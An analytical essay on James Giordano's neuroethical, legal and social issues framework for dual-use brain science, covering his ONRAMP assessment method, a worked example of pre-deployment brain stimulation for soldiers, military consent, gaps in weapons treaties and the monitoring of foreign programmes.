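# James Giordano's neuroethical, legal and social issues framework for dual-use brain science

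## What the framework covers and where it came from

James Giordano is an American neuroscientist and neuroethicist who advises US defence bodies on brain research with both medical and military uses. Since about 2010 he has been building a framework for identifying and managing the neuroethical, legal and social issues (NELSI) that this research raises.

Brain stimulation is a typical dual-use technology. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a clinician holds a coil against the scalp, and its magnetic pulses set off small currents in the brain tissue underneath. Transcranial electrical stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the head. Researchers have developed both as treatments for psychiatric and neurological disorders. In *Weaponizing the brain*, Giordano describes US military medical programmes working on treatments for brain injury, depression and post-traumatic stress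 disorder, and lists both kinds of stimulation among the tools that might improve the training and performance of intelligence and combat personnel. Both settings could use the same machine, but a soldier, unlike a patient seeking treatment, is healthy and may be under orders.

Some cases fall in between. In a *Bioethics Chats* interview with The Hastings Center, a US bioethics institute, Giordano mentioned using stimulation and brain implants as preventive occupational medicine, which would make people more resistant to mental stress and injury. A soldier who receives preventive stimulation before deployment has no disorder to treat, but the purpose is still medical.

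### Brain technology and dual use

Giordano abbreviates neuroscience and neurotechnology as neuroS/T. In *Neurotechnological Progress*, he defines the field as the methods and devices that people use to "access, assess, and/or affect neural systems". He divides these into assessment tools, which include brain imaging, genetic methods and tests for biological markers of disease, and interventional tools, which change the nervous system and include drugs, stimulators, tissue implants and brain-machine interfaces. The division is loose because some drugs and probes both reveal how the nervous system works and alter it, as Giordano and DiEuliis point out in *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)* (2021).

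Dual use is harder to define. Taken literally, the term covers any finding with more than one use, and Giordano and the biosecurity researcher DiEuliis consider that definition of little use because it covers everything. The US National Institutes of Health narrowed the idea to "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research that can be expected to yield knowledge or products that could harm public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The European Commission applies the term to goods normally in civilian use that may also have military applications.

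Brain stimulation can count as dual-use under one official definition but not the other. A stimulator that kept a drone operator alert would fit the European wording because it would have an obvious military application. It is much less clear that it would fit the American wording, since it need not harm anyone's health, and Giordano and DiEuliis note that the American definition implies military uses without spelling them out. In his own work, Giordano uses the wider sense, in which dual use means using civilian or medical research for military, intelligence or harmful purposes as well.

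Technology can also move from military to civilian use, or from civilian to military. In *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, Tennison and Moreno (2012) contrast the internet, which began as a military project and later reached civilians, with neuroscience, where they write that civilian research has run ahead of military research. An ethics review limited to defence laboratories would therefore miss much of the work that armed forces later take up.

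Neuroethics studies the moral questions that brain science and its tools raise. The label "neuroethical, legal and social issues" (NELSI) adds legal and social questions, and extends the older label "ethical, legal, and societal issues" (ELSI). The Human Genome Project set up research on ELSI in the late 1980s, including who should see a person's genetic information and how to protect people if it leaks. The National Research Council's *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), a report by a US scientific advisory body, distinguishes the three terms. Ethical issues concern what people regard as right, and societal issues concern what they regard as desirable. Law often cannot settle either, because it may not cover a new technology or may rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

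### Giordano's posts

A *Conference Report* on a 2009 symposium shows that Giordano then headed the Center for Neurotechnology Studies, which was part of a Virginia research organisation, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *As Neuroscience Applications Expand, Neuroethics Keeps Pace* (2014), he was chief of the university's Neuroethics Studies Program by August 2014, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, had appointed him to its NELSI advisory panel. He also led a task on dual-use brain science for the European Union's Human Brain Project.

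Giordano is now professor emeritus at Georgetown and works at the US military's National Defense University. *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* (Giordano and Schmidle, 2026) lists him, as of August 2026, as head of the university's centre for strategic deterrence and the study of weapons of mass destruction. *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (Giordano, 2026) also lists him as an adviser to the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters.

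These posts are relevant to how one reads the framework. Giordano and DiEuliis wrote their 2021 paper for a Pentagon analysis programme, and they open it by arguing for a "toolkit" of brain-science methods fit for psychological operations and military missions. Giordano and Schmidle want the Department of War to take up eight lines of work on influencing and protecting human thought, the eighth of which is ethical and legal governance. So Giordano wants the United States to develop some of these capabilities as well as govern them. Whether scientists should take part in that work is disputed.

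### Two classes of issue

Giordano sorts NELSI into two classes. The first is inherent in the technology and concerns what a tool measures or changes, how reliably it does so, and what is still unknown about its effects. The second arises as the tools spread and are used, and includes widening applications, misuse, and how markets and governments distribute the tools among people and countries.

Brain-based lie detection raises both issues inherent in the technology and issues that arise from its use. The National Research Council's *Emerging Cognitive Neuroscience and Related Technologies* (2008) records a committee's unanimous view that too little good research existed to support using any single neurophysiological technology, including brain imaging, to detect deception. That problem is inherent in the technology. The committee also thought that neurotechnology might one day help to screen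 terrorism suspects at checkpoints. That use raises questions about whom officials may scan, who sees the result, and what happens to a traveller the machine flags.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose a scanner is right 90 per cent of the time, for liars and honest people alike. In a laboratory where half the volunteers lie, nine in ten of the people it flags are liars. At a border where one traveller in 10,000 is lying, it would flag 90 of the 100 liars among a million travellers, along with 99,990 honest people. Fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be a liar. The same error rate that is a minor technical flaw in the laboratory becomes a problem of justice at the border.

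The uses of brain science also influence the science itself. Giordano calls one form of this "builders' bias", in which researchers use tools to define a normal brain, and that definition is then used to justify applying such tools to brains that fall outside it. He similarly bases the line between treatment and enhancement on the distinctions a society recognises between function and dysfunction. If an army came to regard ordinary fatigue as a dysfunction, stimulation to counter it would count as treatment, even without any new discovery about the brain.

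Giordano concedes that the border between the classes blurs when one considers how people might use or misuse a tool. Most serious problems belong to both classes, so the classification is more useful for spotting gaps in a review than for sorting problems. A safety board that asks only whether a stimulator causes seizures has missed one class of questions, and a panel that debates mental privacy without asking what the scanner can detect has missed the other.

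### The argument for preparedness

Giordano reaches his own position by rejecting two others. One is precaution, which he says tries to maximise benefit and limit harm but ends up "overly proscriptive". He explains this only briefly, but his reasoning seems to be that any science becomes more exposed to unforeseen effects and misuse as it develops, so very few projects would survive if the mere possibility of misuse were enough to stop them. Patients as well as soldiers would then lose the stimulator.

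A permissive approach, by contrast, lets the work proceed and waits to see what happens. Giordano objects that rule-making is slower than research, so a policy may govern "old" science by the time it takes effect. He therefore asks for "some balance of precautionism and assertivism", which he calls a preparatory stance. This means assessing a technology early, with a realistic view of what it can do, and reducing its risks as it develops.

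This argument opposes a view that is rather easy to refute. Few defenders of precaution would forbid everything that someone might misuse. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on environment and development, states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Someone who applied that principle to brain stimulation could run a trial with safeguards and close follow-up, which advocates of preparedness would also recommend.

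The phrase "some balance" also leaves open how much weight each consideration should get. Imagine that an army wants to use stimulation to keep sentries awake. The stimulation appears safe in short studies, but nobody has followed the subjects for ten years. One official waits for the long-term data, while another approves the programme at once, with monitoring and a right to withdraw. Both have assessed the technology early and realistically and are willing to revise their decision, so we cannot tell from preparedness alone which of them is right.

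The framework rules out waiting until a device is in the field to consult ethicists, and it rules out bans based on capabilities nobody has demonstrated. A National Research Council committee took a similar position in 2014. It recommended that agencies screen every proposed military research project, including classified ones, for ethical, legal and societal issues before funding it. It also described "adaptive planning", in which policy makers expect to correct course as new information comes in, so that officials can modify a project or, in extreme cases, abandon it.

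So preparedness is a real position about process, though other people hold it too. It is a compromise about outcomes, and what it recommends has to come from the facts of each case. Giordano could reply that this is deliberate, because he thinks existing ethical principles will not be enough for the varied cultures and settings in which people develop and use neuroS/T. But then the framework depends heavily on his assessment method, the operational neuroethical risk assessment and mitigation paradigm (ONRAMP), which has to give assessors a way to get from those facts to a decision.

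There is also a limit to how early this work can start. Giordano reports that his group's models of neuroS/T and its social effects become unreliable beyond ten to fifteen years, especially for dual use. The 2014 committee accepted that nobody can anticipate the unanticipated. Its modest argument for starting early, and probably the best one, is that working through many foreseeable issues in advance gives officials material for answering the ones they missed.

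The framework's purpose is also ambiguous. In his neuroethics chapter, Giordano wants people to remain "apace" of the technology so that they can guide it. Writing with DiEuliis, he wants the United States to remain "apace and ahead" of its strategic competitors. The same early assessment could serve either aim, but the aims conflict when it identifies a technique that is both dangerous and militarily useful. A finding that a regulator would take as a reason for restraint might lead a planner worried about rivals to hurry.

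Giordano sums up his view of the relation between science and ethics in two slogans. The first, "No new neuroS/T without neuroethics," is a demand on the people who fund and build the technology. To put this into practice, he proposes that national brain-research initiatives set aside a defined percentage of their budgets for NELSI, though he does not name the percentage, and spend the money on issues that the projects they fund are likely to raise. The second, "No neuroethics without neuroscience," means that ethicists should argue from what brain science can do at present. An ethicist who followed it would not, for example, base a theory of mental privacy on the assumption that scanners already detect lies.

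The second slogan is hard to reconcile with looking ahead, because preparedness requires people to discuss uses that do not exist yet. Giordano does not always follow it himself. In *Weaponizing the brain* he writes that advances could help create "super soldiers" or manipulate leaders into acts they would not normally commit. By his own rule, claims this large need evidence about particular techniques.

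### The reports of 2008 and 2014

Much of Giordano's case for urgency rests on two reports from the National Research Council. By his account, the council found in 2008 that brain science had military potential but was not yet wholly viable for operational use, and by 2014 it judged the field viable, valuable and a realistic concern for the military. He says a 2013 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body, and a series of Pentagon white papers supported the later assessment. If a field can go from immature to usable in six years, an ethical review that takes a decade will finish too late.

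The 2008 report is more mixed than this account's "not yet viable" suggests, because the committee's judgement depended on the technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency had asked for a technology warning, a survey of developments over the next two decades that intelligence analysts ought to watch. The committee found that the field was "advancing rapidly" and that the agencies had too few analysts who could follow it. It was sceptical about lie detection but much less so about drugs, writing that existing ones could already modulate and even control some aspects of human psychology.

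For the 2014 report, DARPA had asked for a framework for thinking through the ethical, legal and societal issues of militarily relevant research. The committee used neuroscience, information technology and synthetic biology as its three examples of foundational technologies, and considered how close each was to useful applications. *Redefining Neuroweapons* (DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano, 2020) mistakenly attributes both reports to the "same committee". The National Research Council names a separate committee for 2014, with its own title and remit. The differing judgements therefore came from two groups with different assignments, which is weaker evidence of a sudden leap than one group changing its mind would be.

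Giordano and DiEuliis also point to foreign competition. They expect a "neuroS/T race" and support the claim with a table of Chinese and Russian institutions, headed as research for military and intelligence applications. Some entries are plainly military, such as China's military medical universities and a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. But the research themes listed for China include pain, addiction, tumour biology and neurodegeneration, which are ordinary subjects of medical research. These themes show that a country could use its brain science for military purposes, which is equally true of the American programmes that Giordano describes as treatments for injured soldiers.

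## How to assess a brain technology before it is used

ONRAMP begins with a list of duties that Giordano calls the six Rs. The first, responsibility, covers the other five. Those who develop and use a brain technology must realistically assess the tool and the issues it raises, research its effects in practice, and respond to its benefits and harms. They must also revise the technology, its marketing and its directions for use, and accept regulation that can change as the science does. Most of these duties continue after release, so an assessor who approves a stimulator must reconsider the decision when injuries are reported. Giordano does not assign the duties to anyone in particular. This matters in an army, where the manufacturer controls the directions for use but military doctors hold the injury records.

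Giordano then poses three "primary" questions. What can the tool actually do? How could people use or misuse it, whether to treat disorders or to alter personality? How will markets affect the global supply of brain technology, and who will use those markets for influence? He adds three "derivative" questions about the people making the judgement: whether they will have the insight to see a tool's strengths and limits, whether they will be prudent about when and how to use it, and which ethical system should guide them. ONRAMP includes no way to check an assessor's insight or prudence, so those two questions are in practice warnings.

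### From questions to a decision

Assessors use the six Ws to apply these general concerns to one technology and one proposed use. Giordano (2015) wrote a version for neurosurgery in *A Preparatory Neuroethical Approach to Assessing Developments in Neurotechnology* and later reworded it for any setting.

| Question | Neurosurgery version (2015) | Later general version |
|---|---|---|
| What | Available techniques, with their benefits, burdens and risks | Techniques under consideration, with their benefits, burdens and risks |
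| Why | How the technique acts on the brain basis of a disorder | What the technique can do, and whether alternatives fall short |
| Who | Which disorders and which patients | Which individuals or groups |
| When | At what point in treatment, given age and other illnesses | In a treatment protocol, or under certain conditions at work |
| Where | Large medical centres, private clinics or research trials | Clinics, workplaces or other settings |
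| Which | Funding for fair access and later care | Subsidies for provision, continuing research and care |

Everyone who received an intervention in the 2015 version was a patient. By adding occupational uses, Giordano made room for healthy workers, including soldiers.

Assessors then examine their answers using the six Cs, which extend earlier work by William Casebeer. These are the capacities of the tool, its consequences, its effects on character, continuity of care, consent, and the contexts of use. Their meanings also widened over time. In 2015 "character" meant a patient's patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour, but the later version includes the character of the research and the identity of whole communities. The consent requirement changed from providing as much information as possible to providing the information needed to make participation voluntary.

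The 2015 paper also has a seven-step procedure for reaching a decision:

1. Gather the relevant facts, using the six Ws.
2. Identify the circumstances of the case.
3. Identify the people involved and their roles.
4. Define the ethical problem and relate it to the Cs.
5. List possible actions and give a reason for each.
6. Trace the likely outcomes of each action, using the six Cs.
7. Decide what should be done and why, so as to maximise beneficial consequences in that context.

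Step four mentions only capacities, consequences, character and contexts. It omits consent and continuity of care, but these reappear at step six, so the omission may be a slip. Even so, an assessor who leaves consent out of the problem at step four could easily fail to list, at step five, an action that would protect it.

The later chapter has no counterpart to these seven steps. In *Neurotechnology in National Security and Defense*, a set of slides for a defence audience, Giordano reduces ONRAMP to four tasks, none of which is a decision: evaluate the technology's capabilities and limits, evaluate its possible uses, assess benefits, risks and harms, and place all this in the context of use.

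### Looking ahead

Assessors also need some idea of how a technology will spread. Giordano proposes modelling this for tools with a track record. His group collects evidence from research papers, public media and commercial trends, identifies the areas of society a technology affects, and models how those areas interact. For example, a model of brain stimulation for soldiers might include the rules on medical discharge, because an army that could no longer discharge soldiers for stress injuries would have more reason to prevent those injuries.

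For uses too new to assess this way, Giordano proposes a method of historical comparison called HISTORY, which stands for "historicity and implications of science and technology, ombudsmanship, responsibility and yeomanry". The assessor finds an earlier technology that resembles the new one and studies what happened to it. "Ombudsmanship" means using that history to identify the likely ethical, legal and social problems in a particular setting. "Yeomanry" means working out what the new tool can actually do, and what the people it will affect need and value.

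The assessment depends heavily on which earlier technology the assessor chooses for comparison. The 2015 paper notes that lobotomy was once state-of-the-art science. Someone who compared preventive stimulation with lobotomy would begin with suspicion, while someone who compared it with vaccination, which also exposes healthy people to a small risk, would begin more favourably. Giordano gives no rule for choosing. An assessor could sensibly use several comparisons and record where each one does not fit.

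Giordano would adapt force planning to prepare for the social and ethical effects of brain technology at the far end of a ten-to-fifteen-year period. Military planners use this method to work out what a strategy needs, set requirements, and select the capabilities that best meet them, given limited resources and changing conditions. It seems well suited to estimating how many clinics an army will need for veterans with implants, but it is less suited to deciding whether soldiers should have implants at all, because planners start from a strategic need and look for ways to meet it.

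Giordano argues that forecasts fail beyond fifteen years because science grows in a branching pattern he calls "fractal", science and society keep changing each other, and the range of possible effects becomes too wide to model. Dual use makes forecasting harder because political and economic events change what armed forces want. The speed of development also makes it harder. In *Emerging neuroscience and technology*, a recorded lecture, Giordano (2022) puts the time from an idea to a workable tool at 48 to 60 months. Ten to fifteen years would then allow for two to almost four generations of tools, and the later ones would depend on tools nobody has built yet.

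Forecasts within the fifteen years may also be unreliable. Giordano's chapter repeats an estimate that brain-technology research and its applications would grow by more than 60 per cent by 2025. The estimate has no starting year or measure of growth, so nobody can check whether it was right.

### An example: preventing stress injury in soldiers

Armed forces are already studying related uses. NATO's *Cognitive Neuroenhancement* (2024) reviews research from five countries and lists neuromodulation, which includes brain stimulation, among the promising ways to sustain or improve military performance.

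In this invented example, an army is considering magnetic stimulation for healthy soldiers before deployment. Without it, 100 of 1,000 soldiers would develop a stress injury. Stimulation prevents 20 of those injuries but seriously harms 10 soldiers.

The first duty under responsibility is a realistic assessment, which starts with checking whether these figures are sound. A trial would need about 3,200 soldiers in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 100 injuries per 1,000 to 80. Even if the army had run such a trial, it would still owe the soldiers continuing research, a response to any new harms, revised instructions where necessary, and rules that it could change.

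The primary questions reveal further risks. The stimulator lowers the rate of stress injury by a fifth, but commanders could misuse it to justify longer deployments, and its manufacturer would have a reason to sell it to police forces too. The derivative questions raise concerns about army doctors. Under pressure to keep units at full strength, they may lack the detachment to judge the results or the prudence to delay. They must also choose an ethical standard.

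The assessor now gathers the facts and circumstances. The army proposes magnetic stimulation because training and rest have not prevented enough injuries. Healthy soldiers would receive it at a clinic on the base six weeks before deployment. The defence budget covers the stimulation, but nobody has budgeted for the care of soldiers who are harmed and later leave the army. The people involved include the soldiers, their commanders, the manufacturer, the veterans' health service and the army doctors, who have obligations to both their patients and the army.

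The ethical question is whether the army may put healthy people at serious risk for a benefit most of them will not receive. If the harm is unrelated to a soldier's vulnerability to stress, nine of the ten people harmed would never have had a stress injury.

Possible actions include stimulating everyone, refusing the programme, or limiting it to soldiers at high risk. The assessor then considers the six Cs for each action. The device's capacities and consequences are in the figures. For character, the assessor would ask whether stimulation that reduces distress also reduces a soldier's reluctance to kill. Continuity requires a plan for injured veterans, and consent requires a real chance to refuse. The context would differ between conscripts and volunteers.

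Two assessors can follow every step with the same facts and still disagree at the final one. One gives equal weight to harms prevented and harms caused, subtracts the 10 harms caused from the 20 prevented, and approves the programme for everyone. The other counts harm to healthy people three times, subtracts 30 from 20, and refuses. Any weight above two leads to refusal. The first assessor can argue that a soldier disabled by stress suffers as much as one disabled by a stimulator. The second can reply that the army itself causes the stimulator injury, usually to someone who would have stayed well.

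ONRAMP organises the facts for both of them, but it has no weights and no threshold for approval. "Maximise beneficial consequences" does not specify how many injuries must be prevented to justify one that the army causes. Global-e's *Toward a New Neuroethics in a Multipolar and Multicultural World* (2020) restates the Ws and Cs for international use and adds six priorities, including personal liberty, public health and care for the vulnerable. It calls for a "fair balance" among them but does not give them weights either.

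The procedure can still narrow the disagreement. Suppose screening could identify 200 soldiers who account for 60 of the 100 injuries. If stimulation worked equally well for them, it would prevent 12 injuries and harm two people. Even the assessor who counts each harm three times would approve, because the 12 injuries prevented would outweigh a harm counted as six. Step five helps here because assessors must look for alternatives before they argue about a single proposal.

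Scoring harms would not be an easy solution. In *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, Rahangdale, Schildkraut and Wadsworth (2025) adapt ONRAMP to virtual-reality psychotherapy run by artificial intelligence. They ask reviewers to multiply ratings for the likelihood and impact of each harm. If both ratings ran from one to five, an almost certain nuisance and a very unlikely catastrophe would both score five. Rahangdale and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the scoring. Their stopping rules are more promising. One is to pause or end a session if a patient's distress stays at seven out of ten or higher for more than a minute. An army could similarly commit to suspending stimulation if serious harm reached a stated rate. Officials would still have to choose the rate, but they would do so before they had a programme to defend.

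### Consent under command

Information alone cannot make a soldier's consent voluntary. A soldier who understands every risk of brain stimulation may still agree because refusing would mean disobeying an order, losing a posting or letting the unit down.

Whether an army can legally order soldiers to use a device may depend on how the army classifies it. *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) quotes the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, who says that US military law obliges soldiers "to accept medical interventions that make them fit for duty", but that experimental treatments are a harder case. An army that described preventive stimulation as ordinary medical preparation would therefore have a stronger claim to order it than one that called it enhancement or research. ONRAMP has no safeguard against an army drawing the line between treatment and enhancement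 to suit itself. It needs one because Giordano himself thinks that this line depends on social convention.

Officers appear to take the problem seriously. Sattler and colleagues surveyed 332 people at a British staff college, nearly all of them mid-ranking officers, and 74 per cent agreed that personnel should be allowed to refuse an order to take enhancement pills. Ninety-one per cent supported a free choice about taking part in research on the pills. Support for a right to refuse was lower among officers with more deployments and among those who most wanted the military to supply the pills. Only 28 per cent of the officers invited started the survey, and it left out the enlisted soldiers who would receive many of the orders. It also measured opinions about pills, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a commander wanted a unit to undergo brain stimulation.

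The survey followed workshops on a rival scheme, the Hybrid Framework, which Lin, Mehlman and Abney proposed in 2013. The framework has nine rules for military enhancement, including consent, fair distribution, and accountability for superiors who bully subordinates into accepting it. The accountability rule deals with command more directly than anything in ONRAMP.

Soldiers might still find it hard to use a right to refuse. Workshop participants pointed out that soldiers could feel pressure to consent if a technology helped the mission. They also wanted everyone on a mission to know who had received an enhancement, so that team members could predict one another's behavior. Comrades would then soon find out who had refused, even if soldiers were protected by being able to refuse in private through a doctor outside the chain of command.

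### Choosing an ethical standard

In his defence slides, Giordano asks whether civilian or military ethics should apply to this work, but does not answer. Civilian medical ethics would put the soldier's interests first. Military ethics in the just-war tradition mainly concerns when to fight and how to treat the enemy, so it offers less guidance on what an army may do to its own members.

Cultural differences complicate the choice further. Giordano wants neuroethics to move away from exclusively Western philosophy, and proposes a "cosmopolitan" neuroethics in which communities adapt shared principles to their own circumstances. In *A principled and cosmopolitan neuroethics*, Shook and Giordano (2014) argue that nobody can judge from outside all cultures, because everyone grows up in one, but that people can compare cultures, learn from other ones and change their own. They conclude that cultures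 can work out common principles together, and that brain and behavioural science can help by ruling out moral theories that rest on mistakes about how people think.

They suggest four guidelines, each of which extends a principle of Western medical ethics. Beneficence becomes "empowerment", which means increasing people's ability to live independent and fulfilling lives. Non-maleficence becomes "non-obsolescence", a duty to avoid making people so specialised that they have few choices left. Autonomy becomes "self-creativity", the right to remake oneself, and justice becomes "citizenship", everyone's ability to take part in society as a free and equal citizen.

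Non-obsolescence is especially relevant to soldiers. An intervention that suited someone to combat but made civilian life unbearable would violate it, so an army that accepted the guideline would have to monitor its veterans for years. Empowerment is less help in the stimulation case because it rules out "unreasonable harms", and the two assessors disagree about whether ten serious injuries per 1,000 soldiers are unreasonable.

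Giordano calls the cosmopolitan approach "hypothetical and tentative" and concedes that tensions could arise when communities deal with one another. For example, one army in a joint brigade might treat refusing stimulation as an individual right, while another believes that soldiers owe it to their comrades to accept. If the principle of self-creativity protects refusal everywhere, the second army must give up an important local value. If each army follows its own custom, they no longer share the principle in any useful sense.

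Shook and Giordano limit local adaptation by refusing to let cultures that reserve full moral autonomy for a few people veto a global ethics. They justify this by saying that culture exists to help people flourish and think intelligently about how they live. But science can show only that many cultures have this effect. A society that valued obedience or religious duty more highly could reject the claim about culture's purpose without denying any scientific finding. The guidelines therefore rest partly on a liberal value that some of the communities they are meant for would dispute. Shook and Giordano accept that other versions of cosmopolitanism would produce different guidelines, and global-e describes consensus as "possible (if not yet probable)".

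Another way to begin is to have people from different cultures write the ethical questions together. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes how scientists, ethicists and cultural scholars from several brain-research initiatives jointly wrote such a list for researchers. This gives people from different cultures a say in the questions before anyone asks them to adapt the result, though it does not settle disputes about the answers.

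### Evidence from use

There appears to be no published test of ONRAMP, and no public record of an agency using it to approve or reject a technology. Giordano, its author, was still teaching it in 2022. *A four-part working bibliography of neuroethics* lists a 2016 case analysis in which he discusses the ethical use of deep brain stimulation, but his own analysis could not show whether other assessors would reach the same conclusions. The tools in the adapted protocol by Rahangdale and colleagues are also unvalidated.

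The Hybrid Framework has had at least a small trial. Officers in workshops held by Sattler and colleagues found problems with two of its nine rules. One rule ties enhancements to a legitimate military purpose, but the officers pointed out that a soldier on leave cannot simply stop using a neural implant.

A similar exercise for ONRAMP would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give the same file on preventive stimulation to 20 review panels, ask half of them to use ONRAMP, and compare the issues the two groups found and the decisions they made. The ONRAMP panels would probably find more issues. There is less reason to expect them to agree on a decision, because each panel would still have to choose its own weights.

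## How to oversee research and its military and intelligence uses

An assessment has little effect unless someone pays for it and someone else has to act on it. Giordano wants the ethics share of a national brain-research budget to fund work tied to each request for proposals, the document in which a funder invites scientists to apply for grants. A call for research on memory implants, for example, would come with money to study who could read the data they record. He also asks companies to invest an equivalent amount. The public and private money would support a network of neuroethics centres inside and outside universities, some of them independent of government.

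Tying ethics work to each funding call should keep it relevant, but it also lets the funder choose the questions. A defence agency that wanted stimulators to keep pilots alert could pay for research on side effects and never ask whether pilots may refuse to use them. A centre with its own money could still study that question, which is probably the best argument for the network.

The United States has adopted little of this. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* (Cabrera, Evereteze and colleagues, 2025) reviewed policies issued since 2013, when the government launched its national brain-research programme, the BRAIN Initiative. Some advisory documents had called for at least 5 per cent of the initiative's budget to go to neuroethics, on the model of the Human Genome Project, but the initiative has not set a fixed share. Some of its grant competitions require applicants to discuss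 neuroethical implications, but this requirement does not cover research with other funders, including much military work.

Cabrera and colleagues found only eight documents that met their criteria. Seven were non-binding, and the eighth was a Colorado privacy law. Although the team searched the websites of the Department of Defense, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm, the one document devoted to military uses came from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Their search terms were narrow, and they left out laws and policies that do not concern neurotechnology, so general rules on military experiments with human subjects would not have appeared. The review is good evidence that the United States has few rules specific to brain technology, but not that military researchers work without rules.

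DARPA's NELSI panel may have filled part of this gap. Giordano mentions it in *Neurotechnological Progress* but does not describe its remit or powers. Its title includes the word "advisory", so DARPA could probably decide whether to follow its advice. Judging the panel as oversight would require knowing whether programme managers had to consult it, whether members saw classified proposals and whether they could delay funding. The National Research Council's 2014 proposal for screening before funding was more definite.

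### Gaps in the weapons treaties

American ethics funding cannot restrain a foreign laboratory. The two main treaties relevant to weapons that affect the nervous system are the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). DeFranco and colleagues think both can remain important, but object that the treaties mostly react to weapons already used. The table lists five things that they say the treaties do not account for, beside what the treaties' wording appears to cover.

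| Gap identified in 2020 | How far the treaties appear to cover it |
|---|---|
| Drugs and devices that improve soldiers' performance | Not covered, because the treaties deal with weapons |
| New disease agents made with gene editing or similar methods | Covered by the BTWC if the purpose is hostile |
| Techniques that change the effects of existing agents | Mostly covered if the result is a biological or chemical weapon |
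| Devices used as weapons | Not covered unless they deliver a banned agent |
| A human being acting as a "biological agent" | Unclear, because the phrase could mean several things |

New disease agents are the weakest item on this list. The BTWC bans biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" unless their type and quantity have a peaceful justification. A pathogen edited for use as a weapon is therefore already illegal, though it may be harder to detect. The broad wording here lets the BTWC cover methods its drafters had never seen, although DeFranco and colleagues count the treaties' vague definitions as a weakness.

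Devices are a better example of a gap. A machine that disoriented people with directed energy would contain neither a pathogen nor a toxic chemical, so neither treaty would ban a country from building it. The general law of armed conflict would still limit its use. The treaties also don't cover the hostile use of neurodata, such as brain recordings or genetic information that reveals a person's vulnerabilities.

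The list omits policing, although the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) exempts toxic chemicals used for law enforcement. *The Limits of Dual Use* (Mahfoud et al., 2018), an essay in the policy journal Issues in Science and Technology, points out this exemption and cites the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, in which many of the rescued hostages died from the fentanyl meant to incapacitate their captors. In December 2021 the treaty's member states adopted an understanding that the exemption does not cover the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites this decision as an example of treaty bodies addressing the weaponisation of neuroscience. The decision also shows that states can narrow a gap in an old treaty without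 negotiating a new one.

DeFranco and colleagues describe six ways a government or group could get around the rules. It could hide its research behind a business, or find investors to fund do-it-yourself biologists. It could attract scientists to a country with hostile aims, which they call research tourism, or use medical tourism to encourage ethically dubious clinical practices. It could also describe weapons work as defensive or as intelligence work, or exploit the export codes for dual-use goods.

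Better definitions would not stop most of these evasions, because they conceal the purpose of the research. An inspector who finds a laboratory studying a nerve agent still has to work out whether it is developing an antidote or a weapon. The "defensive" label is especially hard to police, since the United States uses it for its own biodefence research. DeFranco and colleagues say that both treaties depend on members acting in good faith, but this is truer of the BTWC, which lacks the CWC's inspectorate. They also note that Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, leaves each country to write and enforce its own controls.

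Governments appear to check few dual-use exports. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that about 20 per cent of the European Union's exports are dual-use goods and that only 2.4 per cent of those need a licence, or about 0.5 per cent of all exports. That does not prove the controls are lax, because most dual-use goods are harmless. Mantellassi and Madziwa want governments to work out which brain technologies deserve control, and they warn against obstructing medical devices. Requiring an export licence for every magnetic stimulator would delay treatment for depression abroad and do little about a rival that can build its own.

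### Monitoring rivals

To address these problems, DeFranco and colleagues mainly propose closer surveillance of foreign brain science. They want the United States and its allies to track the scientific literature, the activities of universities and research sites, public and private funding, and efforts to recruit researchers. Analysts would also watch commercial products, military postures, and markets that a country could use to gain economic power. The aim is to learn which techniques could become weapons, where research is heading, and which centres and people can make such weapons.

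Their case for monitoring starts from the limits of the treaties. Several countries have military or dual-use programmes in brain science, not all of them open to international inspection. A government that cannot inspect a programme has to learn about it some other way to know which protective measures to prepare. This argument seems right but incomplete, because monitoring can also calm fears. If analysts found that a feared foreign programme consisted of a few sleep studies, officials could drop an expensive plan to match it.

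But monitoring can also intensify the competition that makes it seem necessary. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that states may adopt military neurotechnology for fear of falling behind, and abandon ethical and legal safeguards in the process. Suppose American analysts learn that a foreign military hospital has hired 20 specialists in brain stimulation. The hospital might be treating injured soldiers or trying to enhance healthy ones. If American planners assume enhancement and expand their own programme, foreign analysts may draw the same conclusion about the United States. This could easily start, since the Chinese research themes that Giordano and DiEuliis listed as military included pain and addiction.

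Monitoring is more likely to build trust if each side can correct the other's mistakes. DeFranco and colleagues use "reciprocity" to mean that surveillance and research should support each other, and they do not offer rivals any access to American programmes.

In the same article, DeFranco and colleagues support a better model, a World Health Organization committee's proposal for a central registry of human genome-editing research. States could set up a similar registry for military brain research and record each project's purpose, funder and ethics review. Secret programmes would stay off it, and a committee's disapproval may not stop researchers. DeFranco and colleagues describe a Russian scientist who announced plans for gene-edited embryos after the committee had called such work irresponsible. A registry would still help with the military hospital, because the hospital's government could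 explain the 20 appointments before anyone had to guess.

### Rival ways to oversee the research

In 2018, Marcello Ienca, Fabrice Jotterand and Bernice Elger proposed a neurosecurity framework that combines calibrated regulation, ethical guidelines, and efforts to make neuroscientists aware of possible misuse. DeFranco and colleagues concentrate on foreign competitors' activities, whereas this framework gives much of the responsibility to scientists and their own regulators. It would be useful even without a foreign rival, because a domestic laboratory can also misuse its findings. Education alone may not achieve much, however. Mahfoud and colleagues quote the disarmament scholar Malcolm Dando, a leading advocate of teaching neuroscientists about these risks, who doubts that teaching can match the scale of the problem.

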